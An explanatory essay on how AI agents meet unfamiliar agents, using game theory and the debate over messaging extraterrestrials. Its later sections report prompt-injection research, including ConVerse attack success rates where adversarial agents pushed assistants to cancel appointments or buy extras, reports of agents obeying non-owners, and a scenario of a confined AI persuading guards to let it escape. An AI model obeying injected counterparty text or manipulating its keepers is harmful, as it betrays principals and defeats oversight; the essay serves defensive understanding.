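# How AI agents should approach first encounters with unfamiliar AI agents of unknown intent

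## What happens when two AI agents that do not know each other meet?

An AI agent is software that works on a task over many steps and can take actions such as sending messages, buying goods or running code. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose instructions it follows. Companies and private users now run many agents, and some of these meet agents that belong to strangers. A first encounter is the first exchange between two agents that do not know each other's aims. The agent that receives the first message must decide whether to answer, what to reveal and what to believe, often before any person has seen the message. If it makes a mistake, its principal bears the consequences.

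### What an agent is and whom it answers to

Most agents in use today combine a large language model with ordinary software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes how the two work in a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result and plans again. The study calls the software that runs this loop the harness. The harness can halt the loop until a person approves an action, so the principal decides how much the agent may do alone.

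A stranger's message and the principal's instructions both reach the model as text, so nothing in this design guarantees that an agent obeys only its principal. *Agents of Chaos* reports eleven case studies in which researchers tried to trick working agents, and some of the agents complied with people who were not their owners.

A principal's protection depends on where the agents meet. Inside a company, one organisation controls both agents. On a marketplace with common rules, both sides have at least accepted them. On the open internet, no one vouches for anybody, and Reid and colleagues advise companies to assume that any counterparty there may be adversarial, however cooperative it appears. This is sound advice for building defences, but it does not settle how to reply, because a company that treats every stranger as an attacker also turns away the honest ones.

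### Where agents already meet strangers

Agents already handle part of the trade between companies. The trade-press report *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026) says that AI negotiators for Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone strike binding deals with suppliers, though the supplier's negotiator may still be a person. It is rarer for both sides to use agents. When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026, they found that companies seldom connect agents to one another on purpose. Agents meet anyway, because consumers have begun to send their own agents to customer-service desks that companies built for people.

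Payment firms are preparing for more of this. Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets a merchant see that an agent, and not the cardholder, made a purchase. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, a standards body for online sign-in, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that one question remains open: who or what is on the other end of an agent's transaction, and how anyone would confirm it. (The FIDO Alliance has an interest in the standards that Shikiar proposes, but the question is a fair one.)

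Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, using ordinary language and no preset protocol. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models and their principals were colleagues, so they had little reason to distrust one another. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model. They got worse prices (a broken folding bicycle sold for $38 instead of $65) and did not notice, so a principal whose agent meets a stranger may likewise never learn from the outcome that the encounter went badly.

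Personal assistants have also started to contact one another. Hylak (2026), in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, gives the example of a user who had the assistant Instinct ask their sister's assistant for her Netflix code. This evidence comes from one blog post and concerns the agents of relatives and friends. Hylak points out that an assistant with access to someone's orders and email must judge which questions another agent may ask, which would be harder among strangers.

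Unacquainted agents meet in the greatest numbers on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that appeared in January 2026 and that Meta agreed to buy in March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. The meetings are brief. Over 40 days of activity, *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found that the first comment on a post came after a median of 55 seconds, and that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads. It is also hard to tell who is behind an account, because people can post through agent accounts, and security researchers cited by Reid and colleagues found only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million registered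 agents.

On 23 March 2026, the organisers of AI Village, a long-running public experiment with agents from several developers, told their agents to contact agents outside it. According to AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026), the agents found more than 96 others in public directories and held live conversations with more than 15. Only about 30% of those they found had a working address. (A language model wrote that account, which may contain errors, and the Village agents reported some contacts that turned out not to exist.) One agent they reached blogs under the name Bob. Bob (2026) reports in *An Agent Found Me* that a Village agent read a small public file with Bob's contact details, opened a discussion on GitHub, and asked about lessons from autonomous work, ways of being found and joint experiments. Bob answered and asked whether the other agent kept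 its working state between sessions. Within two days they had published shared notes. Neither account mentions any check on the other side's intentions. Nothing went wrong, but a hostile agent could have exploited the same openness.

### A supplier nobody has dealt with

Suppose a bicycle maker leaves its purchasing to an AI agent. The company needs 40,000 aluminium brackets, for which it now pays $4.00 each, and it has told the agent never to pay more than $4.20. The agent receives a message from another agent that says it represents a bracket manufacturer. The company has never dealt with this supplier. The other agent offers brackets at $3.50 each and asks for the technical drawings, the yearly volume and the price the company currently pays.

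A genuine supplier might well ask for these things, but so might a competitor's agent that collects prices, or a swindler's agent that needs the details for a convincing false invoice. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a research centre that announced its launch in November 2026, starts from almost the same case, in which a manufacturer's agent hears from a possible supplier's agent and cannot check its claims about production, emissions and finances because the records behind them are confidential. The supplier also wants to know that the buyer is serious.

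The purchasing agent can open in seven ways.

| Opening move | What the purchasing agent does | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | Sends nothing, not even a receipt | Misses a real offer |
| Observe | Sends nothing yet, but looks the stranger up in registers and directories | Loses time, and the stranger may notice the search |
| Answer minimally | Confirms receipt and asks a question, with no private information | Reveals that someone reads this address |
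| Disclose | Sends the drawings, the volume and the present price | Cannot take them back |
| Offer a guarantee | Puts up something of value that it forfeits if it breaks its word, such as a deposit with a neutral third party | Ties up money, and a dishonest partner may try to claim it |
| Refuse | Declines and ends the exchange | Misses a real offer and also reveals that someone is there |
| Act against the stranger | Strikes, for example by having the stranger blocked or by exploiting its data | Harms an honest supplier if the suspicion is wrong, and may provoke a response |

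An agent can play several of these in sequence, and can treat different strangers differently. MACH Alliance's *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else's* (2026) describes a prototype in which an invented retailer's agent looks for 100 tents at no more than $94 each. It first observes, by searching a directory and checking the credentials of four supplier agents. The supplier with the best prices fails the check, so the agent never messages it. The agent negotiates with the other three while keeping its price ceiling secret. Unlike the bicycle company's agent, this one chose whom to approach. An unsolicited offer deserves more suspicion than one from a supplier the agent found itself, because the sender may have picked its target.

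### Types, beliefs, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose. In the 1960s the economist John Harsanyi showed how to handle players who lack information about one another: give each player a type, which stands for what that player privately is, and let the others assign probabilities to the possible types. In the example the stranger is friendly if it acts for a real supplier that wants to sell brackets, and hostile if its aim is to harm the bicycle company. (Two types are a simplification. A supplier can be honest about its brackets and dishonest about its delivery dates.)

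The probability that the purchasing agent gives to "friendly" before it has learned anything about this particular stranger is its prior belief, here *p*. A payoff is what an outcome is worth to a player. Some made-up payoffs for the bicycle company, in dollars, show how the two combine:

| Opening move | Stranger is friendly | Stranger is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 |
| Answer minimally | +15,000 | −5,000 |
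| Disclose | +20,000 | −80,000 |

Disclosing figures to a real supplier saves the company 50 cents on each of 40,000 brackets. A minimal answer saves somewhat less, because talks take longer and some suppliers lose interest. Disclosing them to a hostile agent is expensive because the leaked figures weaken the company in every later negotiation.

On average, a minimal answer is worth 15,000*p* − 5,000(1 − *p*), and disclosure is worth 20,000*p* − 80,000(1 − *p*). Silence is best when *p* is below 0.25, the minimal answer is best between 0.25 and about 0.94, and disclosure is best above that. Other numbers would move the thresholds, but the middle range stays wide as long as disclosure can lose far more than it can gain and a minimal answer risks little.

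Giving silence a value of zero assumes that the company can keep buying from its present supplier. If it has no other supplier, silence leaves it worse off and the stranger has leverage. In an early version of the MACH Alliance prototype, where the seller had no competitive rival, the buying agent paid an average of $91.88 a tent, close to its limit of $94, and paid the full $94 in 3 of 20 runs.

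One way to estimate *p* is from how often agents misbehave in general. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) classified 228,684 Moltbook posts and found that 1.48% were explicitly malicious (such as scams and password theft) and 18.28% were toxic, manipulative or malicious. If each figure were the share of strangers who are hostile, *p* would be 0.99 or 0.82, and the bicycle company's agent should disclose at 0.99 and hold back at 0.82. Neither figure deserves that much weight, because both count posts rather than agents, and 10a Labs warns that its manipulative category probably includes too many posts. A post to a whole forum is also unlike an offer to one chosen buyer, so the true *p* for an unsolicited offer could be well below both estimates.

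The prior is a starting point that the agent updates as it learns more. Suppose *p* is 0.8 and the agent asks a technical question about the alloy, which real suppliers' agents answer correctly 90% of the time and hostile agents 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a correct answer raises the probability that the other agent is friendly to (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 0.92. A second correct answer to an independent question of the same difficulty raises it to about 0.97, which is enough to justify disclosure. Agents developed a rough version of this method in *OpenLife* (2026), an experiment that left them running online for months. After some bad experiences, they began to keep a trust level for each contact in memory.

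The calculation fails if the other side adapts to it. If purchasing agents disclose to anyone who gives two right answers, the people behind hostile agents have a strong reason to teach those agents about alloys. Once hostile agents answer as well as real suppliers do, right answers carry no information, *p* stays at 0.8, and disclosure is no longer worthwhile. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone, given beliefs that fit what the others do. "Disclose after two right answers" is therefore not part of an equilibrium here, though there can be one in which every stranger answers well and the purchasing agent still replies only minimally. Reid and colleagues raise the same worry without the mathematics, noting that evidence from behaviour takes many interactions to build up and that an adversary can easily manipulate it.

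### The comparison with extraterrestrials

Astronomers and their critics have argued for decades about a similar decision. Researchers in SETI (the search for extraterrestrial intelligence) look for signals from other civilisations, while those in METI (messaging extraterrestrial intelligence) deliberately send their own. Anyone who detected such a civilisation would have most of the same options as the purchasing agent, from silence to a short reply to full disclosure. Writers on AI agents seldom make this comparison, so the similarities between the two situations have to justify it.

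When two unfamiliar AI agents meet, neither knows the other's intent. A greeting does not reveal it, just as a hostile civilisation could send the same greeting as a friendly one. The agents have no shared history and no common acquaintance to ask. Neither can recall a message once it is sent. In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope to send a short coded message toward a star cluster some 25,000 light-years away, and it is still travelling. Similarly, if a bicycle company's agent sends drawings to a stranger's agent, the company cannot delete them from the stranger's records.

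Contact with extraterrestrials is a useful extreme case because it isolates the problem of how to treat an unknown party. There are no courts, and there may be no second attempt. People have worked on this problem at length, debating whether to announce themselves at all and drafting post-detection protocols, which are agreed rules for the interval between detecting a signal and answering it.

The differences are large, however, and most of them make the agents' position easier. Agents that run on language models share human languages, whereas astronomers might never decode a message from another civilisation. The shared language also creates a danger that astronomers hardly face, because a message that a model can understand may contain instructions for it.

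Agents also meet strangers often, so their operators can base a prior on counts of past encounters. Any prior about extraterrestrials is close to a guess, because humanity has had no confirmed contact. In a negotiation contest at MIT that PYMNTS describes, the winning agent alone went through nearly 400 negotiations. If the bicycle company chooses one bad supplier, it loses money but can still do better next time. But the Moltbook figures suggest that one principal can run thousands of agents, so the next stranger may be the previous one under a new name, and operators then learn less from repeated encounters than it seems.

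Unlike humanity, an agent can refer a hard decision to its principal. In the MACH Alliance prototype, any payment above $9,100 needs a person's approval. Having a principal also limits what an agent may risk, because the secrets it would disclose belong to someone else.

Laws and institutions also help protect the bicycle company, because a swindler who wants its money has to deal with some of its company registers, banks, contracts and courts. So far, they constrain agents only weakly. Anthropic writes that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". Reid and colleagues add that agents' identities are transient, so the threat of dismissal or liability does not deter an agent as it would an employee. A court can still hold an agent's principal liable if someone can identify that principal.

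## Should an agent announce itself or stay quiet?

Before a stranger can cheat the bicycle company, one of them has to find the other. The company can make that more likely by listing its agent in a public directory or by letting it write to unfamiliar suppliers, and less likely by doing neither. The astronomers' arguments for and against METI break down into premises, and most of these are easier to check for AI agents than for aliens. (The astronomers had no such use in mind, so any lesson for agents is an inference from their work.)

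### How the quarrel began

According to Caleb Scharf's *We Better Think Twice About What We Say to ET* (Nautilus, 2022), the first deliberate radio message to another world was three words in Morse code, "MIR", "LENIN" and "USSR", which Soviet researchers bounced off Venus in 1962. Opposition began with the Arecibo message of 1974, when the Nobel laureate Martin Ryle warned that any creatures out there might be "malevolent or hungry" and called for an international ban on such messages. In *The SETI Paradox*, the Russian radio scientist Alexander Zaitsev calls this reaction METI-phobia. Zaitsev guided an international team that sent several messages from a planetary radar in Crimea, starting in the late 1990s, according to *SETI in Russia, USSR and the post-Soviet space* (2019). He counted only 37 hours of transmission in all of history, compared with several years of searching.

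The dispute sharpened in 2015, after Douglas Vakoch and Seth Shostak proposed that the SETI Institute, a research organisation in California, immediately send powerful signals to nearby stars. *Reviewing METI* (Gertz, 2016) reports that the institute refused and that Vakoch founded METI International to do it instead. Elon Musk, the novelist David Brin and 26 others signed a statement against transmitting. The Space Review quotes its central premise, "We know nothing of ETI's intentions and capabilities", and its demand for a worldwide discussion before anyone sends a message. Shostak replied in The New York Times that humanity could do better than to have future generations "endlessly tremble at the sight of the stars" (quoted in Oman-Reagan, *Our Living Message for Extraterrestrials*). Researchers still went on to transmit in October 2017, when they used a radar near Tromsø in Norway to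 send a coded message toward a faint star in Canis Minor, according to Universe Today.

### Somebody has to go first

Zaitsev argues for sending mainly because contact is impossible if everyone only listens. Astronomers estimate the number of detectable civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate of star formation by a series of fractions, such as the share of planets where life appears. Zaitsev adds one more factor, the share of civilisations that transmit on purpose. On Earth, transmitting amounts to less than 1% of searching. If other civilisations behave the same way, the share is close to zero and there is nothing to find.

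Vakoch argues that the younger civilisation should start, because an older one would be better at deciphering a clumsy first message and might no longer use radio in ways that a beginner could pick up. Cortellesi (2020), in *Reworking the SETI Paradox*, quotes him as saying that METI can "empirically test the hypothesis" that a deliberate signal will bring a reply. For this test, Vakoch prefers nearby stars, from which an answer could arrive within a person's lifetime.

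Brin replies in Cato Unbound's *Trust Me, I Know Exactly What’s Out There!* (2014) that an older civilisation could start the conversation far more easily, with a beacon or an occasional "ping" to planets that look alive. No such beacon has turned up, so Brin concludes that advanced civilisations either do not exist or keep quiet because they know something humanity does not. Gertz objects to impatience with the silence, which proves little so far because the SETI Institute has examined fewer than one star in 50 million in the Milky Way, for about ten minutes each.

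Gertz grants that one version of the argument is plausible, in which aliens have already found us and are waiting for us to speak. Many AI agents do wait to be contacted. A customer-service agent, for example, sends nothing until a customer writes to it. Vakoch's experiment is also much easier for an agent, which can send a harmless question and often get an answer within a minute.

But universal silence is unlikely in trade, because sellers need buyers to find them. Sellers therefore pay to announce themselves, and buyers can search without doing so, as the retailer's agent did in the MACH Alliance prototype. The argument that somebody has to go first thus gives the bicycle company little reason to announce itself. It is stronger for agents that gain about as much from being found as from finding others, such as the AI Village agents and Bob, who met only because Bob had published a contact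 file.

### Is it too late to hide?

The commonest defence of METI is that Earth gave itself away long ago. Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2012), in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, worked out how far various signals would carry to a watcher with a square kilometre of radio antennas:

| Signal from Earth | Distance at which the watcher could detect it |
|---|---|
| Messages of the Lone Signal project | 1.5 light-years |
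| Carrier wave of one television station | 50 light-years |
| Narrow-band military radar | 60,000 light-years |
| Narrow-band Arecibo radar | 200,000 light-years |

Lone Signal's messages would not have been detectable even at the nearest star, 4.2 light-years away. The company behind Lone Signal paid for the study, which if anything makes this result more credible. Haqq-Misra and colleagues conclude that past messages added almost nothing to Earth's visibility, but that a long, powerful, narrow-band transmission would increase it.

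METI's opponents emphasize that difference. Gertz points out that its advocates wanted to use Arecibo, which is about 100,000 times more powerful than the leakage they say aliens can already hear. He adds that if aliens have heard the leakage, they already have a message from us, so the sensible course is to listen for a reply. Shostak answers that radar signals are as strong as any deliberate message and show no sign of stopping. Gertz responds that radar beams are narrow and point at asteroids, so they hit a nearby star only by accident, whereas the sender of a message aims at one.

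Haramia (2024), in *Intentional astrobiological signaling and questions of causal impotence*, considers three readings of the claim that there is "no point" in stopping sending messages to aliens. The first is that the messages are too weak to matter, but they may be more noticeable than anything else that leaves Earth. The second is that detection is certain anyway, but nobody knows that. The third is that nobody can tell beforehand whether a given message will be the one that aliens detect. Haramia thinks that only the third fits the evidence, and that it does not excuse the sender. Similarly, someone who posts a guess about a terrorist's identity does not know whether the post will go unnoticed or go viral, but is reckless in either case.

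An agent with a public listing is more literally exposed than Earth is, because anyone can look up its name and address. But the listed address may not work, as the AI Village's agents often found. A swindler who got a reply would learn that the address works and that something there answers strangers. So if the bicycle company's agent has a listing, staying silent doesn't hide its existence but still withholds most of what a swindler needs to pick a target.

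Vakoch and Zaitsev go further and argue that anyone able to harm us must already know about us. Vakoch reasons that advanced civilisations nearby would have advanced receivers, and Zaitsev that a hostile superpower would find Earth through its military radars whether or not we send messages. Their assumption that the power to harm comes with the power to observe is reasonable if the harm has to cross light-years. (Gertz doubts even that, because a bullet-sized projectile might carry a pathogen that destroys life on Earth.) The assumption is much weaker for AI agents, because a swindler needs only an email address and a language model to send a false invoice, not any skill at surveillance. But a swindler can also search a whole directory with almost no effort, so the premise is roughly true only for agents listed in one.

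METI's opponents add that exposure is permanent, because a radio signal travels on for ever and Earth cannot move. A company can withdraw a listing, close an address and open a new one, although old copies may remain in other people's directories. But it cannot take back the information it has sent. For agents, the objection therefore applies mainly to what they disclose and much less to being found.

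### What a stranger might want

The 2015 statement rests mainly on ignorance of intent. In *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, Haqq-Misra (2018) tries to prove that only an actual detection could end this ignorance. The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Haqq-Misra shows that finding out whether a certain program halts would settle whether contact is beneficial. But proving the METI question undecidable requires showing the reverse, that an answer to it would solve the halting problem, and Haqq-Misra does not show this.

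Even without the proof, a moratorium that lasts until we know whether aliens are dangerous would in effect last until somebody detects some. Billingham and Benford (2011), in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging'*, avoid this problem by asking for a moratorium until there is an international consensus, which requires no knowledge of aliens. Haqq-Misra sees three ways to act in the meantime: assume that contact would do harm and stay silent, assume that it would do good and transmit where the cost is acceptable, or assume neither and let people do both at their own expense until one of them succeeds. An agent's operator has records of other encounters, so they depend less on assumptions.

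Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, collected the ways in which contact could turn out. Their categories carry over to the bicycle company quite well, as the right-hand column suggests:

| Outcome | Contact with extraterrestrials | Contact with an unknown agent |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | We merely learn that they exist; they share knowledge; they attack and lose | The company gets a second supplier, or a clumsy fraud reveals a weakness that it then repairs |
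| Neutral | They stay hidden, or turn out to be of no use to us | The stranger never writes again, or sells the wrong brackets |
| Harmful on purpose | They attack out of self-interest, or destroy us because they think we threaten others | A swindler sends a false invoice, or a campaigner's agent publishes the company's prices on principle |
| Harmful by accident | They bring a disease, or lose control of a machine | An honest supplier's agent leaks the drawings |

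Baum and colleagues list more harmful scenarios than beneficial ones, but they give no probabilities and warn that this does not mean harm is more likely. The last row does not fit well in a model with only friendly and hostile types, because an honest supplier with careless software can do as much damage as a thief. Information can also be harmful, and one scenario from Baum and colleagues is a message that works like a computer virus.

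They recommend that a first message contain little beyond simple mathematics. Earlier messages described human DNA, which a hostile reader could use to design a biological weapon. They also advise against looking like a fast-expanding civilisation, because a nervous neighbour might strike first out of fear, as in a Hobbesian trap. Their advice to keep the first message simple is close to the purchasing agent's minimal answer.

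Optimists hope for more, including help with hunger and disease. Pessimists answer that the weaker party to a first contact usually suffers. Baum and colleagues quote the geographer Jared Diamond, who recalls what humans did to the unfamiliar humans and apes they discovered. Humanity would almost certainly be the weaker side, because it has had radio for only about a century, and Gertz considers it vanishingly unlikely that another civilisation is also in its first century of radio. Optimists usually reply that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves, so those that last are peaceful. Gertz counters that dolphins are sociable with one another and still merciless toward squid. Neither side has evidence from beyond Earth, and Scharf points out that we know the benefits of cooperation only from this one planet, where resources are limited.

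The argument from age does not apply to AI agents, because a stranger's agent may run on the same model as the bicycle company's, or on a worse one. But the company would be unwise to assume it has the stronger agent, because the weaker side in Anthropic's market did not notice its disadvantage.

### Who gave permission?

Gertz calls METI (messaging extraterrestrial intelligence) "unauthorized diplomacy". He cites a declaration by the International Academy of Astronautics that asks for international consultation before anyone answers a signal, and argues that the same must apply to messages sent before any signal is detected. But the declaration has no legal force, and Haqq-Misra and colleagues found no guidelines for messages sent before a detection.

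An attempt to write rules for consulting others before sending messages to extraterrestrials (METI) ended badly. Vakoch points out that a committee of SETI researchers voted three times without a majority for prior consultation. Brin, who helped draft the proposal, replies that it had majority support for more than ten years until METI's supporters packed the meetings. Both men were parties to the dispute. According to Brin, Shostak objected that a worldwide debate would end in a ban on all transmissions into deep space.

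Haramia sees a problem with messaging aliens even if none ever listens, because people who send messages in humanity's name may misrepresent the rest of it, even unintentionally. *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (2022) observes that if a message does get through, its senders have already made themselves humanity's speakers and chosen the first words.

This objection ought to be the easiest to meet, because an AI agent has a principal who can give it permission. The AI Village's organisers, for example, instructed their agents to contact others. A directory listing is less clear evidence of permission, because the principal may have chosen to publish it or a developer may have left it there by default. Principals can also give permission only for what belongs to them. The bicycle company can risk revealing its own prices, but its drawings may belong to an outside designer,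 and a personal assistant's mailbox contains other people's letters. Haramia's worry about speaking for others therefore also applies, on a smaller scale, whenever an agent holds information that its principal does not own.

### How often to transmit

Instead of asking whether to transmit, de Vladar (2012), in *The game of active search for extra-terrestrial intelligence*, asks how often. Each civilisation either only searches for signals or also broadcasts its own. Broadcasting costs *c*. A civilisation that picks up a signal without having broadcast gains 1 + *c*, and two that both broadcast gain *ρ* each from the exchange. The others come in two types. Communicative civilisations are harmless, while belligerent ones exploit anyone they hear as long as they themselves stay silent, which costs the victim *e*. If both broadcast, de Vladar assumes something like a cold war, in which each side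 shares little and neither attacks. The payoffs for Earth are then:

| Earth's choice | The others only search | The others also broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | 0 | 1 + *c* |
| Broadcast, and the others are communicative | −*c* | *ρ* |
| Broadcast, and the others are belligerent | −*c* − *e* | *ρ* |

Suppose first that everyone is communicative. If *ρ* is less than 1 + *c*, each civilisation does better by staying silent whatever the others do, and the result is the silent universe that Zaitsev fears. If *ρ* is greater, there are two equilibria, one in which both broadcast and one in which both wait. With belligerent civilisations, de Vladar finds that silence is the only equilibrium. (This too requires *ρ* to be less than 1 + *c*, a condition that his own numerical example breaks.)

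In reality Earth does not know which type it faces. Let *r* be the share of communicative civilisations and *q* the share that broadcast. Broadcasting then pays better than searching alone if

*q* > (*e*(1 − *r*) + *c*) / (*e*(1 − *r*) + *ρ* − 1).

De Vladar's example uses *c* = 1, *ρ* = 200 and *e* = 1,000. If half of all civilisations are communicative, broadcasting is worthwhile only when at least 72% of them broadcast as well. This threshold falls to 34% if 90% are communicative, and to about 5% if 99% are.

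Since nobody knows *r* or *q* either, de Vladar treats every combination as equally likely and divides the combinations into those where broadcasting pays and those where it does not. He then looks for a mixed strategy, a rule to broadcast to a fraction *F* of stars, that gives Earth the same average payoff in both groups. When *e* is large, the answer is approximately

*F* = 2(*c* + 1)/*e*.

A rough calculation explains this. When *e* is large, broadcasting is a mistake in almost every combination. Searching alone gains (1 + *c*)/2 on average, because half of the others broadcast. Broadcasting loses about *e*/4, because a quarter of the others are both belligerent and silent. *F* is that gain divided by that loss, so doubling the possible loss *e* halves the frequency *F*.

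De Vladar puts *c* + 1 at 0.1 to 1 billion euros and *e* at ten trillion, ten times an estimate of the cost of the Iraq war. On those figures, Earth should message between 10 and 100 of the million stars in a sensitive survey. But opponents of METI fear the end of humanity, and an *e* large enough to reflect that loss makes *F* practically zero.

The balancing rule is also questionable. It hedges against not knowing which group of combinations is the real one, and it does not give the highest average payoff. Under de Vladar's own assumption that all combinations are equally likely, a civilisation maximising its average payoff would never broadcast while *ρ* is below about *e*/2, and would always broadcast above that. His rule is nearly the reverse, because *F* falls to zero once *ρ* exceeds *e*/6, so Earth should fall silent just when contact becomes more valuable. De Vladar calls this counter-intuitive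 and explains that a few broadcasts are enough when rewards are high, but it is better read as a sign that the rule is wrong. The model therefore does not tell an operator how many strangers its agent should write to. It does show that the size of the worst loss matters most, and an operator can take steps to reduce that.

### A limit on losses

Haqq-Misra and colleagues write the expected value of contact as the probability of a beneficial response times its benefit, minus the probability of a harmful response times its harm. Neutral responses add nothing. They then multiply the result by the probability that anyone detects the signal, which changes the size of the expected gain or loss but cannot turn a loss into a gain. They don't assign numbers to these terms because nobody knows the values.

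The bare sum is still useful. Suppose that a friendly contact gains *b*, a hostile one costs *L*, and the chance of hostility is *h*. Contact is worth (1 − *h*)*b* − *hL* on average, which is positive when

*h* < *b*/(*b* + *L*).

With *b* = 1 and *L* = 99, contact is worthwhile only if the chance of hostility is below 1%. If something limits the loss to 4, contact with the same stranger is worthwhile as long as that chance is below 20%.

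METI's opponents believe that humanity has no such limit. With *L* at a million, one chance in a million of hostility is enough to rule contact out. The economist Robin Hanson similarly judged very loud radar signals not worth the risk if there is even a small probability that a hostile civilisation hears them, according to Cato Unbound. Careful wording helps only a little. Gertz suggests offering some Beethoven and Maxwell's equations as samples and bartering for the rest, which would protect humanity's bargaining position but still reveal its location.

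The bicycle company can limit its losses before its agent sends any message. It can use an address that works for only one negotiation, store the drawings where the agent can't access them, and require a person's approval for payments above a set amount. Such limits usually reduce the possible gain too, but often by less than they reduce the possible loss. In the earlier example, full disclosure gained $20,000 from a friendly stranger and lost $80,000 to a hostile one, so it beats silence only when the chance of hostility is below 20%. The minimal answer gained $15,000 and lost $5,000, so it beats silence whenever that chance is below 75%, even if the stranger is probably hostile.

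This works only if strangers can't get around the limit. A limit of $5,000 per stranger does little against one swindler using a hundred names, so the company also needs a limit for all strangers together. The harness has to enforce these limits, because a stranger's message may persuade the model to ignore them. Limits on payments also don't protect against leaked prices.

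## Is it safe merely to read what a stranger sends?

The bicycle company's limits are based on the assumption that its agent can at least read a supplier's message without harm. Astronomers usually make the same assumption about SETI. Even Gertz, who opposes sending messages, considers listening the sensible course. A minority of researchers think listening can do harm, and their argument applies better to AI agents than to radio telescopes.

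### Could a message from space do harm?

In *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004), Richard Carrigan of Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, questioned the assumption that it is safe to read an alien signal. Defenders of that assumption argued that alien code could not infect a computer on Earth because the machine's peculiar logic acts as an "impenetrable firewall". Carrigan doubted this and proposed that astronomers decontaminate signals. In a later paper, summarised in Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006), he added that a message could easily be too large for anyone to see what it was for.

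Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, argue that no such procedure can be certain to work. People can print a simple black-and-white picture and study it on paper, so only its meaning can hurt them. But a long or complex message needs a computer. If the sender compressed it, for example, the receiver has to run the sender's instructions for unpacking it.

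The receiver could read the message on an isolated computer, and Hippke and Learned imagine one on the Moon with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. But the message might contain an AI that offers to answer questions. Running the AI is pointless unless somebody talks to it, and it may persuade whoever does. It could offer a cure for cancer in exchange for a little more computing power, or offer the cure to a guard whose daughter is dying. They conclude that if the AI has some chance of escaping in every period, it will escape eventually.

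The last step of the argument is too quick. An AI with a 0.1% chance of escape each year has only about a 10% chance of escaping within a century, and its keepers can switch it off sooner. The argument does show that nobody can guarantee safety while people are using the program. Hippke and Learned themselves consider the risk very small and the possible benefit very large, and strongly encourage reading any message that arrives.

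Other astronomers take the danger seriously but doubt that an alien virus would work. In Gizmodo's *Is SETI at risk of downloading a malicious virus from outer space?*, Milan Ćirković considers the risk real and would cut SETI equipment off from all other networks, but also points out that viruses work by being specialised, so an alien one would have to be "general to a fantastic degree". Andrew Siemion, then a doctoral student in Berkeley's SETI group, thinks the chance of receiving a virus is extremely low and says the group's software detects signals but never decodes them. Siemion concedes that the software does not check its input rigorously, so a sender who knew the software in detail might be able to take over the computer. In *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse* (Cooper, 2026), Michael Garrett, who is leading the revision of SETI's declaration of principles, says the concern is legitimate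 but much depends on whether the signal carries any information.

These replies work better against a virus than against a Trojan horse, a program that people run on purpose. McConnell (*All Your Base Are Belong To Us!*, 2021) thinks a message would probably include programs, because they can compress data and repair transmission errors. The sender could teach a simple programming language, starting from sums such as 1 + 1 = 2. The receivers would then remove the firewall themselves by building an interpreter for that language.

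### When plain text is the program

Hippke and Learned advise humanity to put only plain text, images and music in its messages, since these need no code. But for an agent that runs on a language model, plain text is the dangerous format, because the model already acts as McConnell's interpreter and every stranger knows its language.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the harness joins the agent's standing instructions, the user's request and any outside text into one continuous sequence. Markers show where each part begins, but the model processes all of them in the same way. A supplier's greeting can therefore contain orders that the model may carry out as if they came from the bicycle company, which is called prompt injection. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) finds that in such systems reading can be more dangerous than writing,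 the reverse of what traditional models of computer security assume.

Text can manipulate an agent without looking like an order. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent should pay if the approval is real, but a fraudulent email could use identical wording. A swindler's agent could likewise tell the purchasing agent that its manager has already agreed to share the drawings.

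### How often agents obey a stranger

The experiment closest to a first encounter is Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi (2025), in *ConVerse*. An assistant arranges travel, insurance or a house purchase for its user by talking to a service provider's agent, which works against the user. In 253 attacks, the provider's agent tried to get the assistant to do something unauthorised, such as cancelling appointments, sending harmful emails or buying unwanted extras. It always gave a plausible reason, and usually waited until the second or third turn. These are the results for travel:

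| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Share of the required plan completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55% | 95% |
| Grok 3 | 43% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 79% |
| o3-mini | 18% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2% | 64% |

Haiku may have been safe partly because it got less done, but Sonnet shows that an agent can do the job and still resist attacks. About 61% of the attacks were upselling attempts, so a successful attack often led only to an overpriced extra.

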